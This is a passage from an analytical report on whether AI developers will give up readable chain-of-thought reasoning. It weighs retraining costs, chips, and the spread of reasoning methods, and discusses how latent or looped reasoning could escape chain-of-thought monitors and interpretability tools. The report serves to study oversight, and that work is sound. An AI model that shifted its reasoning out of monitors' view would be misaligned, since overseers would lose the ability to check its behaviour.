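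They then trained the converted model to imitate the original's answers and its probabilities for each next token, at first leaving the layers between the attention layers unchanged. After that, they trained it further on instructions and preferred answers. The whole process used 20 billion tokens, about 0.13 percent of the more than 15 trillion that Meta reported using to train the original, Llama 3. Each hybrid model needed less than five days on eight GPUs, or under 960 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $2,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

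The results depended on how much attention the team kept. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and its conversions to Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks conversations out of ten:

| Share of attention layers kept | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 8.00 | 100 percent |
| One half | 7.32 | 92 percent |
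| One quarter | 6.74 | 84 percent |
| One eighth | 6.48 | 81 percent |
| None | 5.64 | 71 percent |

Converting a model halfway did little damage, but removing attention altogether took away much of its ability. Even the half-converted models lost some knowledge. One based on the newer Llama 3.1 scored 62 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 68 percent for the original. The inherited parameters mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues started the new layers of another model from random numbers instead, its MMLU score fell from 48 percent to 26 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

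### Adding loops to a transformer

Converting a model to recurrent depth is more directly relevant to readable reasoning. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it writes its next word, so it can do more latent reasoning and relies less on its chain of thought. Recurrent depth is also an issue in the dispute over GPT-6 Astra.

McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, converted three transformers of about a billion parameters each. For TinyLlama, which has 22 layers, the procedure was as follows:

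1. Keep the first four layers as an opening section, which processes the text once.
2. Remove the next six layers.
3. Turn the following eight layers into a block that the model can repeat.
4. Keep the last four layers as a closing section, which produces the next word.
5. Add a small adapter that combines the opening section's output with the block's previous output before each pass. The first pass starts from random noise, because there is no previous output yet.
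6. Train the new model, gradually raising the average number of passes.

Converting a transformer this way is possible because each layer adds its result to a shared set of vectors. A later layer's output is therefore close enough to an earlier layer's usual input that training can make the loop work.

The team trained the converted TinyLlama on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text, to repair the damage from removing layers, and then on 26 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included mathematics. The total is about 1.7 percent of the 3 trillion tokens used to train the original. For a fair comparison, the team gave the original the same extra training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

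| Test | Original with extra training | Converted, one pass | Converted, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.2 | 26.5 | 51.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.8 | 9.7 | 14.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.4 | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.5 | 31.6 | 37.7 |

With 32 passes, the converted model matched or beat the original on all four tests, although it had only 73 percent as many parameters. But running it took more computation, because each token went through 4 + 32 × 8 + 4 = 264 layers, twelve times as many as in the original.

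The converted model scored 65 percent on an easier science test with the repair stage and 53 percent without it. In a separate experiment, McLeish and colleagues trained two looped models on 120 billion tokens each, one starting with layers from a trained Llama model and the other with random numbers. They estimated that the two would not reach the same level until at least 950 billion tokens. A developer that already has a good transformer can thus add recurrent depth with far less training than a newcomer would need to build a recurrent model from scratch.

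In the table, the converted model did much worse than the original when run with one pass, so a developer cannot return to a readable design simply by switching the loops off. The developer could go back to the original model if it had kept the parameters, but that model would soon be out of date. The experiments only converted ordinary transformers into looped models, so they do not show what it would cost to convert a newer looped model into an ordinary transformer.

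Other researchers took up the method within a year. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) calls the work of McLeish and colleagues its closest precedent. That paper focuses on preserving the original model's behaviour and making the block's output suitable for feeding back into the block. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) applies the same three-part structure, with a similar adapter, to models that process images as well as text. McLeish and colleagues had published their code and models, which made the method easier to copy.

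The main weakness of this evidence is its small scale. McLeish and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on much larger models and datasets, and the leading models are probably hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments. The results make it plausible that a leading developer could convert a model cheaply, but they do not show how much it would cost.

### A training run compared with a reactor

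Training a leading model from scratch is expensive. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 46 million GPU-hours, or roughly $92 million at $2 an hour. Staff, data and earlier experiments would add to this.

GPT-5 led Epoch's index for 61 days. The table compares it with the planned gas-cooled reactor plant at Long Mott, Texas.

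| | Long Mott plant | GPT-5 training run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.4 billion | About $92 million (assumed prices) |
| Period | 60 years of planned operation | 61 days in the lead |
| Cost per day of that period | About $110,000 | About $1.5 million |

Measured this way, the training run costs about 14 times as much per day as the reactor. This overstates GPT-5's daily cost, since a model continues to earn money after it loses the lead. Still, "cheap retraining" is a misleading name for the advantage AI developers have, because they pay a great deal for each model. They also pay again soon afterwards whether or not they change the design, so only the extra cost of a new design counts as a switching cost.

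A utility that closed Long Mott after ten years would lose five-sixths of the plant's planned life, worth $2 billion if the cost is spread evenly over that life. If a model stays useful for a year, a developer that replaced it after six months would lose $46 million by the same method, and one that waited for the next planned training run would lose nothing.

These opportunities come often. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the leading model changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and a company sometimes overtook its own earlier model. Counting only clear differences would lengthen some of the leads, but they would still be far shorter than the life of a reactor.

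The rapid turnover also makes delay risky. If a new design delays a release by seven weeks, the developer could miss a typical leader's entire time in the lead. This risk may be a stronger reason to keep a familiar design than the price of training. Developers have frequent opportunities to change designs, but so far they have mostly trained more transformers.

### Failed runs, skill and software

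Some of the remaining work comes from replacing training methods that fail under the new design. McLeish and colleagues ran into this with the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to adjust each parameter during training. When they trained the looped model with AdamW, a standard optimizer, its errors suddenly grew until the calculation broke down. A newer optimizer, Muon, kept the training stable. The choice made little difference for the ordinary transformer, so a team with years of experience of such models might not have expected the problem.

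A failure like this costs little when the model has only a billion parameters. In a $92 million training run, a design that raised the chance of failure from 5 to 25 percent would add about $18 million to the expected cost, nearly the whole $20 million in the hypothetical case. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how the risk of failure could cost a developer more than the conversion itself. Trials on small models reduce the risk, although some problems may appear only at full size.

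Some of the skill needed to avoid such failures comes from practice and is hard to write down. A company can hire people who have it, but few people have trained a very large model with an unfamiliar design.

Switching designs also takes software work, because engineers have spent years making transformers run quickly. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with speculative decoding, a method in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If a guess is wrong, a transformer can discard the stored data for the rejected tokens. A recurrent model such as Mamba has already mixed those tokens into its hidden state, so it needs an earlier copy of the state or has to recompute it. The team's first version ran a Mamba model 1.5 times as fast on an older GPU but gave no improvement on the newer H100. To make the model run up to twice as fast on the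 H100, they had to combine several operations into one specially written program. Specialised chips could require more work of this kind.

### Using AI to rewrite software

AI systems now do some of this programming, which should make a change of design cheaper. For example, Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to translate 535,496 lines of it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun had memory errors that the Rust compiler can detect before a program runs. Sumner writes that until very recently a project of this kind could not realistically change its language.

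He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the writer's reasoning. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about another 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests.

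Sumner merged the new version after 11 days. The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that three experienced engineers would have needed a year. He also reports that the translation broke 19 known things that had worked before, all of which have since been fixed. Sumner is not neutral, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version is in everyday use.

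The time saved may matter more to an AI developer than the money, because competitors quickly overtake leading models. A developer could use the same approach to rewrite its training programs and the software that runs its models. This code is fairly easy to check, since engineers can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the outputs.

But Bun was an unusually favourable case, because Claude had a complete program to translate and a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. AI does less well without the original code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the best score as 56 percent on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild real programs from scratch. Faster programming also does not shorten the training run or show in advance whether a new design will work at full size.

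### Safety tests and interpretability tools

Safety work also has to be adapted to a new design, and some of it transfers more easily than other parts. Many safety tests give a model a task and examine its answer or actions, so the developer can run them on any architecture, though it has to repeat them after a conversion. Wang and colleagues judged their converted models mainly on conversation, knowledge and reasoning, but a company would also need to check whether its model still refused dangerous requests.

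Interpretability tools are harder to move, because researchers use them to work out what a model is computing from its internal vectors. The tools usually have to be refitted for each new model, even when the architecture stays the same. A change of design can also undermine the method. In the converted TinyLlama, for example, the same eight layers may run 32 times for each token, and a pattern might mean something different on the second pass than on the thirtieth. Researchers would have to check whether it does before they could trust the tool.

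Tools that monitor the chain of thought would still run on a looped model that writes out its reasoning, but they might miss more of what influenced its answer. Safety staff would have to remeasure how often these tools catch bad behaviour, perhaps by training test models to misbehave on purpose.

AI could write much of the code for new safety tools. But nobody has the equivalent of Bun's test suite for interpretability, because researchers rarely know what a large model is computing. An AI system could produce a tool that runs without errors but gives wrong explanations. AI assistance may therefore reduce the work of leaving a readable design faster than it reduces the work of overseeing the replacement.

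A developer that changes its model's design bears only part of the burden. It pays for its own failed training runs and new software, and it benefits if the new design succeeds. But its safety staff share the work of rebuilding tests and tools with universities, government institutes and customers that have their own monitoring systems. If a company releases a model before this work is finished, the public bears some of the risk. Outside researchers can prepare by studying published looped models, such as those of McLeish and colleagues, but these are tiny compared with the leading models, whose internals most researchers cannot inspect.

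A developer that weighs only its own expenses will omit these outside costs from S, the switching cost in the earlier condition. In the hypothetical case, switching away from readable reasoning gained the developer $50 million and cost it $40 million. Suppose adequate safety tests and tools for the new design would cost another $15 million. If the developer is allowed to release the model without them, it still gains $10 million by switching. If a regulator made it pay for them before release, the total cost would rise to $55 million and the developer would keep its readable design.

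## Chips and data centres

Switching to a new model design is cheap partly because the new model can run on the same chips as the old one. If each design needed its own chips, a developer would also have to replace equipment worth billions of dollars. The claim that AI resists lock-in therefore depends on little hardware being tied to one design. That is true when a developer switches between two kinds of transformer, but not when the new design departs from the arithmetic behind today's neural networks.

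### The hardware lottery

A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this pattern, and its main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out backpropagation and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but deep neural networks took about three decades to win wide acceptance.

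Hooker blames much of the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU can run any program, but it works through instructions largely one at a time and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. A network with many layers needs an enormous number of simple multiplications, and the channel could not supply the numbers fast enough.

Training a neural network requires many simple calculations at once. So do video games, for which engineers had built graphics processors (GPUs), and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on these chips. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

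Software can have a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to systems built from logical rules, and neural networks were cumbersome to write in either. Hooker admits that such effects are hard to measure, because nobody can find out how a failed idea would have done on different hardware.

### Why transformers suit graphics processors

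Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication. Suppose a model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, and one step in a layer multiplies them by a matrix, or table, of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the step takes 1,000 × 4,096 × 4,096 multiplications, or about 16.8 billion. None of them depends on the result of another, so a GPU can do thousands at the same time. It can also fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for many tokens.

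A traditional recurrent network processes one token at a time, so the GPU does only 16.8 million multiplications per step and may have to fetch the whole matrix again for the next token. Engineers can recover part of the lost efficiency by processing many texts at once.

Some designs suit GPUs even less well. In a capsule network, small groups of artificial neurons repeatedly adjust which larger group receives their output. Hooker cites research showing that these networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators built around matrix multiplication. Neuromorphic designs imitate the brain more closely, using artificial neurons that send a brief pulse only when their input crosses a threshold. This could save a great deal of energy on a suitable chip, but it involves little of the large, regular arithmetic that GPUs do best.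 Hooker lists neuromorphic, analogue and optical computing among the directions that struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use.

The independent researcher Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest option, and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. That may help explain why transformers are ahead of neuromorphic designs. It explains less well why they overtook convolutional networks, which also rely on matrix multiplication and owed their success to GPUs.

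Chips can also change to suit a method once it has proved useful. Pruning, for example, removes individual parameters that contribute little to a network. This reduces the number of calculations needed but leaves irregular gaps, which most chips in 2020 could not exploit. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to fix this because demand was clear, and some of the first chips to support such gaps were already on sale. Chip designers would probably support latent reasoning in a similar way if it became profitable.

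### How much hardware is already in place

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after first-quarter earnings. Only part of this buys AI chips. The rest includes land, buildings, power connections and cooling, which last much longer than chips and can serve almost any kind of processor. The Southern railways had a similar advantage when they changed gauge in 1886, because most of their original investment was in ground that the crews did not have to alter.

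The chips themselves have short lives. Hooker cites an estimate that specialised hardware is worth making only if it is used for more than three years, and large cloud companies have commonly spread the cost of their servers over five or six. If a company scrapped $10 billion of accelerators two years into a five-year life, it would lose $6 billion, three times the loss from closing the Long Mott reactor plant after ten years. So hardware could make switching very expensive, even though it wears out quickly.

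The company would rarely lose the whole amount. It could keep running its existing models on the old accelerators and buy different ones for the new design. Rapid growth makes this easier, because the four companies plan to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025. If spending keeps rising at close to this rate, the equipment they own today will soon be a minority of what they use.

But someone must first develop the different accelerators. Hooker estimated that this costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, based on 2019 figures. Newer companies have spent more. Etched (2026), an American start-up that makes systems for running AI models, reports that it has raised $1.9 billion and took three years to deliver its first rack of equipment.

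AI may be shortening chip development. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken a chip called Jalapeño from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024, about two years before the announcement. The two timelines may start at different stages. By the longer one, a new chip still takes about as long to develop as it did in 2019.

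### From general processors to wired-in models

How hard it is to switch to a different model design depends on how specialised the hardware is. A CPU can run any model, so a developer would need only new software, but CPUs are too slow to train a leading model. GPUs and TPUs are faster but somewhat less flexible. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, credits Google's TPU with 30 to 80 times higher performance per watt on neural networks. These accelerators can still run many kinds of network, though a developer may have to write new programs to make an unfamiliar one run fast, as Wang and colleagues did for Mamba.

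Jalapeño is more specialised than Nvidia's Rubin processors. It handles only inference (running a trained model to answer users' requests), whereas Rubin can also train models (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*, 2026). OpenAI says it designed the chip for "current and future LLMs" (large language models), so it evidently wanted to leave room for new model designs.

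Etched once took a much bigger risk with Sohu, a chip it described in an early announcement as having the transformer architecture built into its circuits. The company claimed that no chip ran transformers faster, but conceded that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks. If the industry had moved to another architecture, the chip would have been almost worthless.

By 2026 the company was describing its products differently. In June Etched (2026) announced more than $1 billion in customer contracts and listed Mamba among the models its systems were running, and in August it again mentioned designs other than transformers. These are the company's own claims, and eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) reported in July that Etched had not named any customers. In August the trading firm Jane Street said it had tested the chip and was pleased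 with the early results. If the company's claims are accurate, the best-known attempt to tie a chip to the transformer has led to a more flexible product.

The Canadian start-up Taalas has gone furthest in the other direction, by wiring a single model into a chip. A GPU generating text has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Taalas avoids this delay by making the parameters part of the circuit. The company told The Next Platform (2026) that a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that uses them. The design can be this compact because the stored numbers never have to change.

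Taalas's first chip, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator and reports the company's figure of 17,000 tokens a second for each user. According to CNX Software (2026), customers can change how much text the model takes in at once and fine-tune it with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that modify its behaviour. Customers need a different chip to run a different model.

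Taalas says that it can turn a new model into hardware in two months. That is very fast for a chip, but slightly longer than the seven weeks that the median leading model stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index. A hardware version of the best model would therefore often arrive after a competitor had overtaken it. Leading models are also far larger than the 8 billion parameters that fit on one chip. A model with 800 billion would need 100 chips, and the owner would have to replace all of them to change the model.

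| Hardware | Example | What it can run | What a developer needs to change design |
|---|---|---|---|
| General processor | CPU | Any model, but large neural networks only slowly | New software |
| Accelerator for matrix multiplication | Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU | Most neural networks | New software for most neural networks, new chips for a neuromorphic design |
| Inference chip for language models | OpenAI's Jalapeño, Etched's systems | Several kinds of language model, by the makers' accounts | Probably new software for another language model, new chips for other designs |
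| Chip with a model wired in | Taalas's HC1 | One model, with small adjustments | A new chip for each model |

Large companies are taking the last kind seriously. AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors, completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). But AMD plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). It expects GPUs to keep most of the AI market because they can support new models, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*.

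Yazdanbakhsh argues that hardware designed for the transformers of 2020 may go out of date if newer ones use a different form of attention or take in longer texts. A chip can therefore be too specialised even if transformers remain dominant, so he recommends hardware that engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Spending also suggests that buyers prefer flexibility. Etched's contracts, at a little over $1 billion, equal about 0.14 percent of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, and Etched says even its systems are not limited to transformers. Very little installed hardware therefore seems to be tied to the transformer alone, although a great deal is tied to matrix multiplication.

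### Why the same chips can run hidden reasoning

Readable and latent reasoning use the same arithmetic. McLeish and colleagues' looped TinyLlama model reuses its matrices on every pass, which needs no new kind of circuit. Each pass can also process a whole training text at once, so a looped transformer keeps the parallel processing that made ordinary transformers suit GPUs.

Some other forms of latent reasoning lose part of this advantage. If a model feeds a vector back to itself in place of each written token, training has to produce those vectors in order. But reinforcement learning on written reasoning has the same drawback, since the model has to write tokens one at a time. Neither approach has the irregular structure that made capsule networks so slow.

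The amount of computation doesn't clearly favour readable reasoning either. The original TinyLlama puts each token through 22 layers, and the looped version with 32 passes puts it through 264, which is 12 times as many. The looped version would therefore use less computation only if latent reasoning replaced more than eleven-twelfths of the text. If the original wrote 1,200 tokens of reasoning, for example, the looped version would have to write fewer than 100. This rough comparison leaves out memory use, but it suggests that which version uses less computation depends mainly on how well the model reasons and only slightly on the chip.

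The hypothetical developer described earlier would gain $50 million by abandoning readable reasoning, at a cost of $40 million. If it also had to develop a new chip, even Hooker's lowest figure of $30 million would raise the cost to $70 million, and the developer would keep readable reasoning. A looped model needs no new chip, so the cost would remain $40 million and the developer would abandon readable reasoning.

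Ordinary transformers are easier to oversee because they need to write out long chains of steps. A looped transformer can do more of that work before it writes anything, yet it runs on the same equipment. Hardware can therefore keep the transformer family in use without preserving the written steps that make oversight easier.

The hardware lottery could also work against safety. If researchers invented an architecture that was easier to understand but relied on many small, irregular operations, it would run slowly on existing accelerators. Its supporters would have to persuade somebody to pay for new chips before they could show that it worked at full scale, whereas developers could try a looped transformer straight away on the accelerators they already have.

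### Could chips favour a safer design?

Faster chips might help indirectly by making readable reasoning quicker and less costly. At the HC1's claimed speed, a model would write 10,000 tokens of reasoning in about 0.6 seconds. Latent reasoning is attractive partly because the model can write less, and this advantage shrinks when writing is fast and cheap. If faster chips cut the hypothetical developer's gain from $50 million to $35 million, switching would no longer be worth the $40 million cost.

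The same chips would also speed up latent reasoning, though. A model that needed twelve times as much computation for each token would still generate about 1,400 tokens a second if its speed fell in proportion. Wired-in chips might suit looped models particularly well, because every parameter takes up space on such a chip and the looped TinyLlama had only 73 percent as many parameters as the original. It is hard to predict which kind of reasoning would benefit more.

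A more direct approach would be to wire an approved model into the chip, which is the closest any current hardware comes to locking in a medium of reasoning. McLeish and colleagues had to retrain their models before loops worked well, so an ordinary transformer in fixed circuits could not easily become a looped one. Customers would also know that nobody had altered the main parameters since the safety tests.

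It would still be an incomplete safeguard. Low-rank adapters could change how the model writes its reasoning, perhaps into a shorthand that people cannot follow, so the chip would also have to exclude unapproved adapters. Fixed parameters also preserve mistakes. If testers later discovered that the model helped users with something dangerous, the owner could add a filter or an adapter, but would need new chips to correct the model itself. The developer could also keep training and running other models on GPUs.

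Engineers might instead try to make a general accelerator that blocks looped models. This would be difficult because a looped model reuses the same layers, which gives the chip nearly the same sequence of calculations as a very deep ordinary transformer. The chip could detect repeated reads of the same parameters, but an ordinary model also rereads its parameters for each token it generates. A developer could also disguise the loop by storing several copies of the repeated block, though this would take some extra memory.

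Chip companies also have little commercial reason to build in such a limit. Customers would get a less capable product, and those who wanted latent reasoning could buy from a competitor. OpenAI now designs its own chip, so it would have to impose the limit on itself. A government could require the limit, but its ability to enforce it would depend on its control over chip supply. Even then, the accelerators that companies already own would not have the limit, and most would keep working for several years.

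## How reasoning models spread from one laboratory to many

Cheap retraining and general-purpose chips do little for a developer that does not know how to build the new design. Open publication and the large number of developers are also supposed to weaken lock-in, and the spread of reasoning models can test both claims. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and by November 2025 at least six other companies had released their own.

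### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning but gave no details, so competitors knew the approach worked but had to figure out the method themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so in four months. In January 2025 it released a model called R1, with its parameters and a paper explaining the training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported the following percentages of correct answers, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model, has the same base as R1 but not its reasoning training.

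| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics but knew far fewer facts. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. According to the same analysis, open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek had a head start, because its researchers had published R1's main training algorithm in early 2024, before o1 came out.

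### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The model received a question with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
2. It wrote 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. A program rewarded attempts that had the right answer, or code that passed the tests, and that followed the required layout.
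4. The training procedure compared each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
5. It then adjusted the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step uses the formula

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. An older method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing the attempts with one another avoids that expense.

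R1-Zero was given no instruction in how to reason, and the program that graded its answers did not evaluate its reasoning. During 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its work.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the right language. Next, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 correct solutions from this model, leaving out those with mixed languages or very long paragraphs. It trained the base model on these solutions and 200,000 examples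 of other tasks, then finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

When Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. DeepSeek thus accepted a small monitorability tax, which is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. No regulator had asked it to do this. It did so because people prefer text they can read. An overseer can also read text in one language, although it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

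All this took 147,000 GPU-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $294,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek disclosed the figure in material accompanying the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the company had already spent about $6 million on the base model. The $294,000 also excludes salaries and DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model. Even so, a company that already had a good base model could add reasoning for about 5 percent of the base model's cost and roughly double its AIME score, so it had very little reason to keep the older training method.

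### Did publication cause the spread?

The dates below come mostly from Epoch AI's list of models.

| Company | Reasoning model | Date | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | No |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1 | January 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini | February 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | No |
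| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | No |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Yes |

The order of these releases makes it doubtful that R1's publication was the main cause of the spread. Alibaba released its model before R1. xAI and Anthropic followed R1 within about five weeks, probably too soon to have started from DeepSeek's paper. The large companies seem to have been working on similar methods already, and they had seen from o1 that the effort was worthwhile.

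Publication probably mattered more to developers with less money and fewer specialists. By September 2025, users had downloaded the R1 model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where it was the most popular of its kind. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could check and improve its algorithms.

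The magazine calls such openness rare for an AI company. Leading laboratories now publish less about their methods than they once did, so "open publication" describes academic researchers and some Chinese companies better than it describes the companies with the most capable models. But secrecy doesn't protect a method if competitors can learn it another way.

### How methods spread without a paper

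Distillation, in which developers train one model on text another model generated, can pass on an ability without revealing how the original model's developer produced it. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. At the average length Guo and colleagues report, those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of the number used to train DeepSeek's base model. The smaller models learned to reason well without any reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek had filtered the examples for readability, so the models also learned to write readable reasoning.

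Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek found that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that its base model may have learned from them indirectly.

A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1. Latent reasoning would make it harder still, because a model that reasons in vectors produces no written chain of thought to copy. This gives a developer another commercial reason to abandon readable reasoning, though a fairly weak one if it already hides the text. An open-weight developer would not benefit, since anybody could run its model and record the vectors.

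Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including the practical skill that papers leave out. *DeepSeek-R1* lists at least five contributors as having left the company, none of them among the 18 core contributors. It does not say where they went, so the list is not evidence that methods reached a competitor.

Latent reasoning shows that publishing a method is not enough to make it spread. In December 2024, a month before R1, researchers at Meta published a method called Coconut. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to write out its reasoning in full, then removed the written steps in stages, starting with the first, and had the model feed its internal vector back to itself instead. On school mathematics problems, the model needed an average of 8.2 passes through its layers, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, but its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower.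 It did better than written reasoning on two tests of logic. A paper on recurrent depth followed in February 2025, and McLeish and colleagues published their method for converting ordinary transformers later that year.

For more than a year, as far as outsiders could tell, no leading developer used any of these methods. Reasoning in text spread within months of o1 because OpenAI had demonstrated a large gain in a leading model, whereas Coconut reported a mixed result on a very small one. Readers of the paper could see the possible saving, but nobody knew whether a full-scale model would achieve it.

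Recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became known through a press report. Competitors could already read about the technique, but they learned from the report that a leading company had apparently thought it worth using in its best model, which small experiments could not establish. Rivals became more interested without OpenAI having to publish anything.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

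Open-weight developers seem to need about half a year to match a new capability from a leading company. Epoch AI estimated the lag with its capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, meaning that the open-weight model beat it in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the test scores. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

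The lag grows to six months under a stricter test, in which the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the leader it is catching up with. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier. The evaluation included 70 short tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Later, in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

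| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 7 months |
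| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

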